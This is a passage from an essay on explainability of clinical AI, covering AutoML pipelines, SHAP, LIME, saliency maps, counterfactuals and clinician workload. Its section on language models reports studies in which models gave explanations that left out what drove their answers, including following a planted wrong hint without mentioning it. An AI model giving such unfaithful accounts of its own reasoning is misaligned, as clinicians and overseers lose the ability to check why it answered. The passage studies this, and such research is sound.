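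The last step was statistically significant but accounts for only about a tenth of the gain. Most of the improvement came from fitting to the local population and using more information. Imrie and colleagues say they meant to show how the tool works, not to build the best possible diabetes model, and comparing simple and complex methods this way is one of the tool's strengths. They filled in missing values before dividing people into training and validation groups. If they used everyone's data to do this, the two groups were not entirely separate, which could make the results look slightly too good.

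The software includes seven explanation methods. SHAP, the feature-attribution method Festor and colleagues used, gave the highest rank to HbA1c, a measure of average blood glucose over recent months. Age and sex were not in the top 20. Imrie and colleagues suggest that age matters less because the volunteers were all between 40 and 69, and sex because diabetes is about equally common in men and women. This may be right, though a knowledgeable reader can find a reason for almost any ranking. They made a more convincing check without an explanation method, by splitting people by HbA1c. Among those with lower values, QDiabetes Model C did worse than the simpler Model A, and AutoPrognosis did better than both.

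Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Automated machine learning with interpretation*, reviewed 118 healthcare articles that combined some form of automation with some form of explanation. Feature engineering was automated in 95, model development in 31 and data preparation in only 18, with some articles counted more than once. The review cites just five for filling in missing values. Its definition of AutoML includes neural networks that outline organs on scans, so it covers much more than systems like AutoPrognosis. Yuan and colleagues recommend more work on automating data preparation, the least studied stage and the one where the error with the missing lactate occurs. More automation without a record of what the software filled in would make that error harder to spot.

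Published AutoML models are still mostly in research rather than live care. *Methodological Approaches to and Reported Performance of Applications of Automated Machine Learning*, a rapid review on diabetes risk, found that most studies used past data from a single centre, with little testing elsewhere. Urgent care looks similar. *Use of Automated Machine Learning for Classifying Hemoperitoneum on Ultrasonographic Images*, which covers detecting blood in the abdomen after injury, calls for a large prospective study and integration with hospital systems. *AutoML accurately predicts endovascular mechanical thrombectomy in acute large vessel ischemic stroke*, which predicts outcomes after doctors remove a clot from the brain, also leaves deployment to future work.

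Automated model building has had some use outside the laboratory. Imrie and colleagues put their diabetes score on a public website, and they list a national system for planning hospital capacity in the UK during Covid-19 among the applications of the first AutoPrognosis. Neither guides a doctor treating a deteriorating patient. A hospital can run an AutoML model without publishing anything about it, so the literature can't rule out use at the bedside, but it lacks good evidence of how such models perform there.

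### Showing the whole pipeline

Khuat, Kedziora and Gabrys (2022), in *The Roles and Modes of Human Interactions with Automated Machine Learning Systems*, argue that AutoML should make human involvement unnecessary but still possible. Many tools don't give people that option, because they hide how they built the model. Researchers have responded with software that displays the pipeline. *PipelineProfiler* (2020) lets users compare the steps of many pipelines side by side. XAutoML, from Zöller and colleagues, also shows the data as they leave each step.

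In XAutoML, a developer could discover the missing lactate by clicking on the input, where the cell is empty, and then on the imputation step, where the value is 1.4. XAutoML also recalculates its explanations for whichever step the user selects, so an attribution can refer to the original measurements or to the processed values. To explain a complex model's overall behaviour, it fits a small decision tree to the model's predictions and displays how closely the tree matches them.

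Before building the tool, Zöller and colleagues asked 36 people to rank 24 kinds of information by how much each would help them trust AutoML. About a third were domain experts, and 17% overall worked in healthcare. The domain experts cared significantly less than the others about seeing the complete pipeline, mostly because they wouldn't understand the algorithms in it. They cared more about what the columns in the original data meant. That seems reasonable, since a doctor can object to an imputed result for a blood test that was never done without knowing which imputation method produced it.

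The same 36 people then used a standard AutoML display followed by XAutoML. Their average trust in the models rose from 2.77 to 4.00 on a five-point scale. Everyone used the two displays in the same order, so familiarity may account for part of the rise. More importantly, higher trust is an improvement only if the models are reliable. To find out whether seeing the pipeline makes people safer, researchers would have to plant a fault such as the false lactate and count how many people notice it.

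Developers can also restrict the search to interpretable models. Zöller and colleagues cite earlier work in which this caused no significant loss of performance, which fits the strong results for Cox models in both AutoPrognosis papers. But they add that a readable final model doesn't explain the steps before it. Several of AutoPrognosis's options for step 2 merge the original measurements into new variables. No nurse could use a decision tree that splits on whether "component 4" exceeds 0.7, even if the tree is short. For a tree to be readable at the bedside, developers also have to restrict its inputs to measurements that clinicians recognise, and to visibly mark every value that the software filled in.

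### Language models that build the model

AutoML software such as AutoPrognosis still requires some programming. *CliMB* (Saveliev, Schubert and colleagues, 2024) adds a chat assistant to AutoPrognosis 2.0, so that a clinician can upload data, describe the problem in ordinary language and receive a model with a written report. The assistant follows a fixed plan, to which Saveliev and colleagues added a check for leakage (inputs that give away the answer) because the clinicians who tried the system regularly overlooked it. This is some of the more useful evidence on what medical expertise can catch, because these clinicians understood the variables and still missed the leakage until the software prompted them to consider it.

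In blinded assessments, more than 80% of 45 clinicians preferred CliMB to GPT-4, a general-purpose language model that is now several generations old. This preference doesn't establish that either tool produces a safe model, and Saveliev and colleagues describe CliMB as a proof of concept. CliMB keeps the code it generates and lets the user read it, which is more than many AutoML tools offer, but this only helps users who can read code.

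Later systems leave more of the work to language models. *AutoHealth* (2026) divides health-data modelling among several agents, as does DoctorAgents. In DoctorAgents, one agent writes the code for a pipeline, a second repairs it when it crashes, a third criticises it in plain language, and a fourth edits the code in response. A logging agent records what changed and whether results improved. This could give a safety officer a readable history of why the pipeline looks the way it does, which conventional AutoML lacks. But the logging agent periodically summarises its notes and discards those it rates as unimportant, so a hospital that wanted the history would have to save the full log separately. The written reasons may also be only a plausible account of a change that happened to raise the score.

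The gain in performance is uncertain so far. For deaths in intensive care, the specialised version of DoctorAgents scored 0.520 on a measure that suits rare outcomes, against 0.509 for TabPFN, a ready-made model for small tables. The DoctorAgents score varied by about 0.076 between test groups, so the difference could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues also used another language model, GPT-5.4, to check whether the inputs made clinical sense, and acknowledge that it is an imperfect judge. It rated a higher proportion of inputs as good than it did for two rival systems. Its criteria included clinical validity and mathematical correctness, but an input like "hours since the last lactate" can meet both and still be a record of how worried the staff were.

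### When the model changes after release

Clinical models go out of date. Saveliev and colleagues say that risk scores need regular updates because patients and available measurements change. Imrie and colleagues add that clinical practice changes too, and that an update may require new regulatory approval. AutoML makes the technical part of refitting easy, but besides changing the weights, a new search can select a different algorithm, build different inputs and fill in missing values differently. Imrie and colleagues note that some methods are random enough to produce different results when run twice on the same data.

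Refitting a model can change its explanations even when the patient stays the same. Suppose that in the old model, lactate added 0.9 to a man's risk score and his pulse added 0.2, while in the refitted model lactate adds 0.4 and pulse adds 0.7. Both total 1.1, so his predicted risk is unchanged. This can happen because pulse and lactate often rise together, so a model can use either one with similar accuracy. A doctor who saw the first explanation on Monday and the second on Tuesday might conclude that the man's lactate was improving.

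Refitting can also make what clinicians have learned about a model out of date. A nurse who knows that the software treats a missing lactate as normal can allow for it. If the next version handles missing values differently and nobody tells her, she will correct for a fault that no longer exists and may miss a new one. Hospitals can train Epic's second sepsis model on their own patients, so a doctor who changes hospitals may find the same product name with different inputs driving the score.

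Imrie and colleagues show how to estimate the accuracy a model would gain from new data or variables, but they don't measure how much its explanations would change. Those changes would be easy to test for alongside the usual monitoring after release. Before switching versions, a hospital could run both on the same few hundred past patients, including some with missing test results, and have a clinician review the cases where the predicted risk barely changed but the main reasons for it did. Staff would then need a short note about the differences, and the version number should appear next to every explanation.

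## How are explanations computed, and how far do they reflect the model?

After refitting, a model can give a patient the same risk as before but for different reasons. Even when the model hasn't changed, two explanation methods can give different reasons for the same output because they compute different things.

### Shapley values

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the feature-attribution method discussed in the last two sections. It uses the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a payout among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs, and the payout is the difference between a patient's predicted risk and the average prediction.

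Suppose a model uses only lactate and blood pressure to predict the 58-year-old man's risk. With neither input known, it predicts 10%. With lactate alone it predicts 30%, with blood pressure alone 20%, and with both 50%. How much lactate adds depends on whether the model already has the blood pressure:

| Order in which the model receives the inputs | Lactate adds | Blood pressure adds |
|---|---|---|
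| Lactate, then blood pressure | 20 points (10% to 30%) | 20 points (30% to 50%) |
| Blood pressure, then lactate | 30 points (20% to 50%) | 10 points (10% to 20%) |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 25 points | 15 points |

The two values add up to 40 points, which is exactly the rise from 10% to 50%. For any number of inputs, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

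Here n is the number of inputs, S is a group of inputs that leaves out input i, and v(S) is the model's prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The sum runs over every such group. The fraction is the share of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i, so in the example it is always one half.

A Shapley value measures how far an input moved a particular prediction from the average prediction. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing credit among the inputs has a particular set of desirable properties. Their proof covers only how the credit is divided, so it doesn't help a doctor who wants to know something else.

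A SHAP bar chart also does not show whether inputs interact. On their own, lactate and blood pressure would add 20 and 10 points. Together they add 40, so 10 points come from the combination. High lactate with low blood pressure is worrying, and a doctor would probably like to know that the model reacted to the combination. SHAP splits those 10 points equally, so the chart shows 25 for lactate and 15 for blood pressure, just as it would if each had added that amount independently.

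Treating an input as "not known" is also difficult, because most models need a number in every field. The software fills the gap with values from other patients and averages the predictions. If it draws each value independently, it will produce combinations such as a lactate of 9 with perfect blood pressure, which may be almost absent from the model's training data. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) points out that SHAP's general-purpose shortcuts assume independent inputs and a linear model. Developers need some shortcut because the number of groups doubles with every added input. The AI Clinician's 48 features would form about 281 trillion groups.

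The explanation also depends on the choice of comparison patients. If the software compared this man with other intensive care patients, whose average risk was 45%, there would be only 5 percentage points to divide. Lactate might get hardly any of them, since many of those patients also have a high lactate.

These figures, including the 25 points for lactate, describe how one model responded to his data, not what is making him ill. Another model might use urine output instead and give lactate no points, and he would be just as sick. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) describes how this confusion arises when engineers hand over a ranked list of inputs. The engineers think they have explained the model, while the people making decisions want to know what would happen if they intervened.

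### Local surrogate models

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, replaces the complex model with a simple one that applies only to patients much like this one. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) describes it as a local approximation around a given prediction. The software makes many altered copies of the patient's data and runs the complex model on each. It then fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum, to the results, giving more influence to the copies closest to the original. The weights in that sum show the doctor how the predicted risk would change if the patient's measurements were slightly different.

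Whoever sets up the method chooses how much the copies differ from the patient, and that choice can change the explanation. Suppose the predicted risk rises by 10 points for each mmol/L of lactate between 2 and 4 and is flat above 4, and the man's lactate is 4.4. If the copies have lactates between 4.1 and 4.7, the fitted slope is zero and lactate seems irrelevant. If they are spread evenly from 2.4 to 6.4 and weighted equally, the fitted slope is about 3.5 points per mmol/L, which doesn't match the model anywhere in that range because its real slope is 10 below 4 and zero above.

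LIME also makes its copies at random, so running it twice on the same patient record can produce two different explanations. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) compares the two methods and notes that LIME's weights need not add up to the prediction.

### Heat maps

If the man has a chest X-ray and an image model labels it as pneumonia, the usual explanation is a heat map, which colours the parts of the image that most affected the output. Some methods calculate how fast the output changes as each pixel changes. Others do the same calculation on a coarser grid from one of the network's last layers, which produces smooth blobs.

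A heat map shows where in an image the model found something, but not what it found. This can expose an obvious fault, such as a bright spot on a metal marker in the corner of the film. But if the lower left lung lights up, the model may have responded to a patch of infection, the edge of the heart, or a texture that comes from the X-ray machine. A radiologist who already suspects pneumonia will naturally assume it was the infection. Cynthia Rudin gives the example of a picture of a husky, where the heat map for "Siberian husky" looks much like the one for "transverse flute".

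Some heat maps barely depend on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced trained networks' weights with random numbers. The maps from several methods changed, but other methods still produced similar maps, which mostly traced the edges in the picture. Those maps would look convincing over a chest X-ray even if the model had learned nothing.

### Counterfactuals and rules

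In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) compared counterfactual explanations with two other kinds on a working neural network that predicts whether a ward patient will die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. For a high-risk patient, their software looked for the fewest inputs it could replace with another patient's values to bring the predicted risk below the 95th percentile.

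In their example, the counterfactual was a lower heart rate, a lower breathing rate, a higher blood pressure and less delivered oxygen. The first three are signs of a healthier patient. Delivered oxygen is a treatment, and the model presumably links it with danger because staff give more of it to people who can't breathe well. A reader who took the counterfactual as advice would reduce the patient's oxygen. Usually, many sets of changes would cross the threshold, but the software shows only one. In this study it drew the replacement values from 100 past patients, so a different 100 might have produced a different counterfactual.

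The same researchers tested rules, which list conditions that are enough to keep the prediction unchanged. For the same patient, the rule required a lactate above 1.4 at one time point and, about five hours later, delivered oxygen above 21%, a breathing rate above 20 and a heart rate above 92. As long as those held, changing anything else was unlikely to take him out of the high-risk group. These thresholds are not clinical danger levels. A lactate of 1.5 meets the rule but is normal, and ordinary air is 21% oxygen, so the oxygen condition only means that he was getting some extra oxygen.

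Their attribution method, Integrated Gradients, can be misread in a similar way. It gave delivered oxygen a score of 4.5, measured in standard deviations relative to the patient's other scores, but a busy nurse could easily read that as 4.5 points of risk.

The 39 nurses and physicians in the study liked attributions best. On a scale from −2 to +2, they rated the increase in their trust in the model at 0.54 for attributions, 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for rules. In all five cases, the model rated the patient as high risk and an expert agreed, so nobody saw a false alarm. Brown and colleagues judged whether the explanations seemed reasonable but did not test whether they matched the model. The ratings can guide screen design, but a hospital can't use them to judge whether the added trust was deserved.

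### Similar past cases

Software can also show the doctor a few earlier patients who resemble the current one, and what happened to them. It measures the distance between patients, using either their recorded values or the numbers a neural network computes internally for each patient, and retrieves the nearest.

Showing similar past cases suits the way doctors talk about patients and answers a question they ask. But which cases appear depends on what counts as similar. Two patients matched on age, pulse and lactate may still be a poor match if only one has visible fluid overload. If three of the five nearest patients died, that doesn't make the current patient's risk 60%, because five is a tiny sample and their doctors may have treated them differently. Unless the model itself predicts from similar patients, the cases also reveal little about how it reached its prediction. They are closer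 to a second opinion, which might be useful as long as nobody presents it as an explanation of the model's prediction.

### Faithfulness and stability

One way to test faithfulness is to delete the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and check whether the prediction changes more than it does when low-ranked inputs are deleted. The test is reasonable, but like SHAP, it has difficulty with missing values. A large change may mean that the deleted inputs mattered, or it may mean that the model handles incomplete patient records poorly.

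Stability is separate from faithfulness. An explanation is stable if it changes little when the method is run again or when the patient's values change by a trivial amount. A program that always gave lactate as the main reason would be stable but usually wrong. A faithful explanation can also be unstable when the model itself is unstable. For example, if a decision tree splits patients at a lactate of 2.0, moving from 1.9 to 2.1 changes the model's reasons, and smoothing the explanation to avoid confusing the doctor would make it less accurate.

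### When two methods disagree

Two methods can explain the same output differently, which is known as the disagreement problem. Sometimes both are right. For the man with a lactate of 4.4, LIME with a narrow range would give lactate no weight, because the curve is flat there and a small change wouldn't alter his predicted risk. SHAP could rank lactate first, because it compares him with ordinary patients and his lactate is much higher than most of theirs. Either result usually appears on the screen as "main factors".

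In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) showed disagreements between two explanation methods to seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. The alerts came from a tool that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, when a patient will trigger the hospital's early-warning score. Each method listed three main factors for each alert. For one patient, one method ranked first the vital sign that later triggered the score, while the other method left it out. For another patient, both methods listed the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

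The clinicians weren't much bothered, as long as the alert was accurate. Twelve of the 14 indicated that an alert would lead them to review the patient, with the explanation as one consideration among many. Six said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, and three said different explanations can lead to the same decision. Three said ambiguous factors could cause confusion.

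This attitude is sensible for an alert. If the next step is to go to the patient, it hardly matters whether the screen attributes the alert to the pulse or the breathing rate. But whether a doctor accepts a recommended dose may depend on the reason given. One senior doctor in the study said they would use such a tool to decide whom to see first but not to choose a drug or dose.

However, the study tested this tolerance under easy conditions, because every alert the clinicians saw was correct. At a real bedside, nobody knows yet whether an alert is correct. When it may be false, conflicting reasons could be a useful warning or just noise, and the interviews don't show which.

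The clinicians also tended to judge explanations by whether they fitted their own thinking. One doctor preferred a method because it matched his or her existing beliefs. Such a match makes an explanation plausible, but a plausible explanation can still be unfaithful to the model. The researchers' standard has a similar weakness. They treated an explanation as more correct if it named the vital sign that later triggered the alarm, but the model might have predicted the alarm from something else, in which case they would have marked a faithful explanation as less correct.

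### The case against explaining black boxes

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, argue that current methods cannot reassure a clinician about an individual decision. The explanation always leaves something for the reader to interpret, as with the highlighted patch of lung, and people tend to interpret it to fit what they already believe. Explanations also have errors of their own, which hospitals rarely measure, so a doctor who is unsure about a prediction must also judge whether its explanation is right.

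Ghassemi and colleagues would instead put the effort into thorough validation, in the developer's own data and elsewhere. Medicine already takes this approach with some drugs. Doctors prescribed paracetamol for decades with only a partial understanding of how it works, because they had good evidence that it worked. Ghassemi and colleagues do accept explanations as a tool for developers and auditors looking for faults across many patients.

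Rudin (2019), in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, agrees that explanations of black boxes are unreliable but concludes that developers should build readable models from the start. An explanation that matched the model completely could replace it, so any explanation that falls short of this must be wrong for some patients. A simple surrogate that agrees with the black box for 90% of patients misdescribes it for the other 10%, and the doctor doesn't know which ones. Rudin also argues that hospitals don't have to give up accuracy to avoid this problem, because a carefully built interpretable model often does about as well as a black box on tables of meaningful measurements. The Cox models in the last section came close to doing so.

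*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a famous example of what a readable model can reveal. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a rule-learning program trained on the same records produced a rule that asthma lowered the risk of death.

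In the records, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other patients because hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the rule that asthma lowers risk to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the care that lowered their death rate. The team decided against using the neural network because it had probably learned the same rule, and nobody could check what else it had learned.

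Caruana and colleagues later applied a generalised additive model to the same problem. It adds up one curve for each input, plus a few terms for pairs of inputs, so a doctor can inspect each curve and a developer can change or remove one that makes no medical sense. Removing the asthma term may not be enough if another input, such as an inhaler prescription, carries the same information.

The asthma example is also a good reply to Ghassemi and colleagues. Testing the model on more past records would not have caught the rule, because patients with asthma really did die less often. The model would have passed at any hospital with the same admission habits. A trial in which the model decided who went home could have exposed the fault, but only by endangering patients with asthma. Finding the fault safely required someone to look inside a model and know enough medicine to object to the rule.

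The asthma case supports Rudin less than people often assume. The dangerous rule was found during development, when no patient was waiting, and a SHAP summary of the neural network might well have shown asthma lowering the risk too. Readability also doesn't guarantee that anyone will look. Hospitals ran Epic's first sepsis model with antibiotics among its inputs. An interpretable model isn't always available either, because no points score works on the pixels of an X-ray or the words in a doctor's typed notes. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to build language models with simpler and more readable internal connections, but these models perform worse or have to be impractically large to make up for it.

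Another reply to Rudin is that an explanation can leave things out and still be useful. Barez and colleagues cite the philosopher Fleisher, who argues that an idealised account of a model may be enough to understand it. That seems right for learning how a model generally behaves. But at the bedside, a simplified explanation helps only if the doctor knows which patients it doesn't fit, and post-hoc methods seldom identify those patients.

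Rudin's default is therefore better for predictions from a table of vital signs and blood tests. A hospital that buys a black box for this should ask the seller how much more accurate it is than a simpler model.

### When a language model writes its own explanation

Language models complicate this because they produce explanations in fluent prose without a separate explanation method. When a doctor describes a case, the model writes several steps of reasoning, called a chain of thought, and then an answer. Because the steps read like a colleague thinking aloud, readers may take them for a record of how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues found that 14 of 35 recent medical papers on chain of thought relied on it as such a record for their methods or safety claims.

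Barez and colleagues consider a model's written reasoning faithful only if the answer depends on the stated steps and the steps leave out nothing critical, though they don't have to include every internal operation. They also ask for sound reasoning, but allow that a model can reason badly and report it faithfully.

A language model's explanation of its answer can differ from how it computed that answer. When researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, they found that it partly used a kind of lookup for adding something near 36 to something near 60. Its written explanation described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. The answer was correct and the method it described would work, but the explanation omitted part of what the model did.

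Most tests of AI explanations in medicine change the question and check whether the answer changes, without looking inside the model. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) removed one fact at a time from 30 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They sampled 50 responses for each version, then compared how much each fact affected the answers with how often the explanations mentioned it. On their scale, 1 means the two match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. With only 30 questions, the margins of error are wide, so the ranking of the models means little.

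In one of their cases, a 19-year-old collapsed at cheerleading practice and refused further fluids and food. Her mental state on arrival affected Claude's answer most, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They almost always cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which mattered much less. A doctor who checked every reason in the explanations would have missed the fact that most affected the answer.

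*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi et al., 2026) tested three newer models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 exam questions. Each step of reasoning had to quote the part of the question it relied on. When the researchers blacked out one quotation at a time and reran the model, the answer changed for only about 10% of the steps. They also report that removing steps corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoiled right ones. The two groups were very unequal in size, because each model had originally got only 8 to 14 questions wrong, and overall accuracy fell slightly when steps were removed.

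Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six other models and 150 questions. Removing a concept that the model had cited changed the answer 23.3% of the time. The rate was about 21% for correct answers and about 40% for incorrect ones. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only about 9% of their cited concepts, so a second model's agreement on an answer does not necessarily confirm the first model's reasons.

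These low percentages probably overstate the problem. If someone deleted the fever from the notes of the man who also had a fast pulse, low blood pressure and a high lactate, a good doctor would still suspect sepsis, and it would still have been honest to list the fever as a reason. When several findings support the same diagnosis, no single one is necessary. This may also explain why correct answers did worse in the test, since easy questions tend to have plenty of clues. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one step at a time gives only a lower limit on how much the steps matter. Matton and colleagues' approach is less affected by this because, across 50 responses, it can detect a fact's influence even when the answer isn't reversed.

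An experiment with misleading hints gives clearer evidence of how far explanations reflect the model. Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each question saying that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it in about half of the cases but was just as likely to follow it.

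Following the hint is defensible, because the model can't know that the person who supplied it was wrong. Barez and colleagues also cite other researchers' warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. But when a model with about 90% accuracy changes its answer because of one sentence, and then gives medical reasons for the new answer, its explanation omits what the doctor most needs to know, which is that the hint changed the answer. The tests used exam questions and models that have since been replaced by newer ones, so the rates at a hospital today could be quite different. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in how researchers test these systems, and treats the study by Afolabi and colleagues as the closest to a solution so far.

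An unfaithful explanation can still be a useful argument. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a study of written radiology cases, step-by-step reasoning seemed to help physicians judge whether the model's answer was correct. They could compare the reasoning with the case, whether or not that reasoning had produced the answer. But they couldn't check an influence that the text never mentioned. In a hospital, such an influence could be a line in the referral letter saying "probably just a urinary infection", which works much like the planted hint.

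## Do explanations reduce or add to a clinician's mental workload?

An explanation can match the model exactly and still take up attention that a busy clinician doesn't have. Step 4 of the argument from urgency was that clinicians are already overloaded, but this supports giving them explanations only if the explanations reduce their mental workload.

Cognitive load is the mental effort a task demands at a given moment. People can keep only a few things in mind at once, so a doctor comparing tonight's blood pressure with yesterday's while remembering two drug doses has little room for anything else. Part of the load comes from the difficulty of the case itself, as with a patient who has heart failure and possible sepsis. The rest comes from how the hospital presents the information, for example when the lactate result is on one screen and the fluid chart is on another. A better display can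 reduce only this second part.

### Measuring mental effort

Researchers often measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that people fill in after a task. They rate the task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, their effort and frustration, and how badly they think they did. In the "raw" version, the score is the average of the six ratings, each from 0 to 100. A doctor who gives ratings of 70, 10, 60, 65, 35 and 30 scores 45. If an explanation cut the mental demand rating from 70 to 40, the score would fall to 40, but a 30-point drop in frustration alone would lower it by the same amount.

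Because of the last rating, a doctor who feels sure they did well gets a lower workload score, even if the diagnosis was wrong. An explanation that makes doctors overconfident could therefore appear to reduce their workload.

Response time doesn't depend on self-assessment, but it is ambiguous. Twenty extra seconds could mean that the doctor was confused or was checking something important. Eye tracking uses a camera to record where people look and for how long, and sometimes how wide their pupils are, because pupils tend to widen with effort. Pupils also widen in the dark, which makes their width harder to interpret on a ward at night. If a nurse looks at a bar chart for four seconds, the recording doesn't show whether she understood it. None of these measures means much unless researchers also check whether the person made the right decision.

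### Interruptions and false alarms

A nurse who is calculating an infusion rate when an alert appears has to stop, deal with the alert, and then remember where she was. She may have to start again, or she may skip a step. A study that times only how long she spends on the alert will not measure the delay or errors that follow.

Frequent false alarms also add to a clinician's mental workload. Alarm fatigue is the tendency of staff to respond more slowly, or not at all, after many alarms that didn't matter. This reaction is partly reasonable. In Wong and colleagues' study, only about one in every four to eight patients flagged by Epic's second sepsis model had sepsis. A nurse who has found nothing wrong with the last six flagged patients has good reason to doubt the next alarm, but that patient may have sepsis.

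Explanations accompany false alarms as well as real ones. Suppose that reviewing a patient's chart takes two minutes and reading the explanation takes 20 seconds. If the nurse reviews every chart in full anyway, the explanation adds 20 seconds to each alert. If it lets her dismiss more than one alert in six without a review, it saves time overall. Those dismissals also have to be safe, which time measurements can't show. Raising the alert threshold would reduce both reading and interruptions, but the system would then miss more patients.

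### Less searching, more reading

An explanation can spare a clinician the search for relevant data, but the clinician also has to read it. The clearest evidence that explanations can reduce workload comes from AICare, a system that predicts whether dialysis patients will die within a year and whether women carrying more than one baby will give birth early. It draws the patient's risk as a curve across all their visits, ranks the inputs by importance, and adds a summary written by a language model.

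In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested the copilot, AICare, with 16 clinicians, from medical students to chief physicians. Each assessed five patients with AICare and five with a static summary of the same record. Some started with AICare and some with the summary, so practice should not have favoured either. The average NASA-TLX workload score was 41.6 with AICare and 47.5 without it, a statistically significant difference. Confidence rose from 3.29 to 3.71 on a five-point scale. Accuracy rose from 62.5% to 72.5%, but the researchers compared it for only eight clinicians, and the difference could easily be chance.

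With AICare, workload scores fell by 5.8 points for junior clinicians and 6.0 for senior ones. Zhu and colleagues describe the drop as particularly pronounced among juniors because it was statistically significant only for them, but with such similar drops, the result gives no reason to think that AICare helped juniors more.

Among the nine experienced clinicians with usable screen recordings, the average time per case rose from 114 to 132 seconds with AICare. Among the three juniors, it fell from 111 to 75 seconds. Neither change was statistically significant, so AICare may slow experienced clinicians, but this has not been established. In the recordings, the experienced clinicians also checked more than the juniors. They hovered over points on the risk curve about 2.1 times on average, compared with 0.6 for the juniors, and switched more often between the patient's history and current results.

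An extra 18 seconds, if the difference is real, hardly matters when assessing a dialysis patient's risk over the next year, and may be worthwhile. The juniors' speed isn't clearly a benefit, because their accuracy was lower with AICare, 60% against 73%, though three people are far too few to tell whether that was more than chance.

The evidence suggests that explanations sometimes increase clinicians' cognitive load. In the abstract of their survey, Gambetti and colleagues write that this happens frequently, but they don't count how many of the 31 evaluations measured load or found an increase, and only a few of the studies they describe are relevant. Less experienced clinicians found one tool for diagnosing spinal fractures mentally demanding. Practitioners who tried a diabetes tool found its SHAP charts too complex and preferred simpler bar charts. In focus groups about a paediatric intensive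 care model, clinicians favoured displays that took less effort.

The studies in the survey were also small, with a median of about 16 participants, and only nine had 30 or more. Many could therefore have missed a moderate increase or decrease in workload. Over 80% used post-hoc explanations, so the survey offers little evidence on whether a readable model, such as a points score, is less tiring to use.

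Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested the effect of explanations more directly. Twenty-eight health professionals, mostly radiologists, diagnosed breast ultrasound images in five rounds of ten. They worked alone in the first round and received the AI's diagnosis in the second. The third round added the probability of each diagnosis, the fourth added the suspected tumour's location, and the fifth also marked which areas the AI was more and less confident about. After each round, participants answered two questions about mental demand and stress, based on the NASA-TLX.

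None of the additions significantly changed mental demand, though the estimates were all slightly lower than with the AI's diagnosis alone. Stress rose by 0.39 on a five-point scale when the tumour's location appeared. That increase was statistically significant, but it was one of six comparisons, so it isn't strong evidence. Stress was lower again in the final round, which had the most detail, so the amount of information is a less likely cause. Everyone went through the rounds in the same order, so tiredness and practice could have affected the results.

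Rezaeian and colleagues also found that people took longer when the AI's highest probability was below 90% than when they saw no probability. They may have looked more carefully because the figure was low, which would be a sensible use of the time. But images that are difficult for the AI are probably difficult for radiologists too, so people might have slowed down anyway.

### Why the results differ

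The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they compared different things. The AICare experiment replaced a static record with a prediction, interactive charts and a written summary all at once. The charts alone could account for much of the improvement, and hospitals can chart a patient's haemoglobin without AI. To isolate the effect of the explanations, researchers would have to give another group the same charts and predictions without the reasons. The breast-cancer experiment did compare explanations with the same AI's diagnosis alone, and reported mental demand barely changed.

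The tasks also differed in how much searching they involved. At one of the kidney units that supplied AICare's data, patients had an average of 19 recorded visits, with up to 66 measurements that could change between visits. A ranked list could save clinicians a lot of searching in those records. A radiologist looking at a single ultrasound image can already see all of it, and an outline around a possible tumour adds something to check.

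The interface also affects workload. Several AICare users complained that the risk chart became messy or overwhelming when they displayed multiple measurements at once. The system's overall usability score was 63.9 out of 100, which Zhu and colleagues call marginally acceptable.

Explanations probably reduce mental workload when they replace a search and add to it when the clinician already has the relevant facts in view. Neither experiment tested this by varying only the amount of searching. The experiments also didn't reproduce a busy ward, since the AICare participants worked in a quiet office with a researcher and the breast-cancer participants took part online.

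For the 58-year-old man with possible sepsis, an explanation would probably help a doctor who has just come on shift and doesn't know him. It would probably be much less helpful to a nurse who has been at his bedside for an hour watching his blood pressure fall.

### What clinicians ask for

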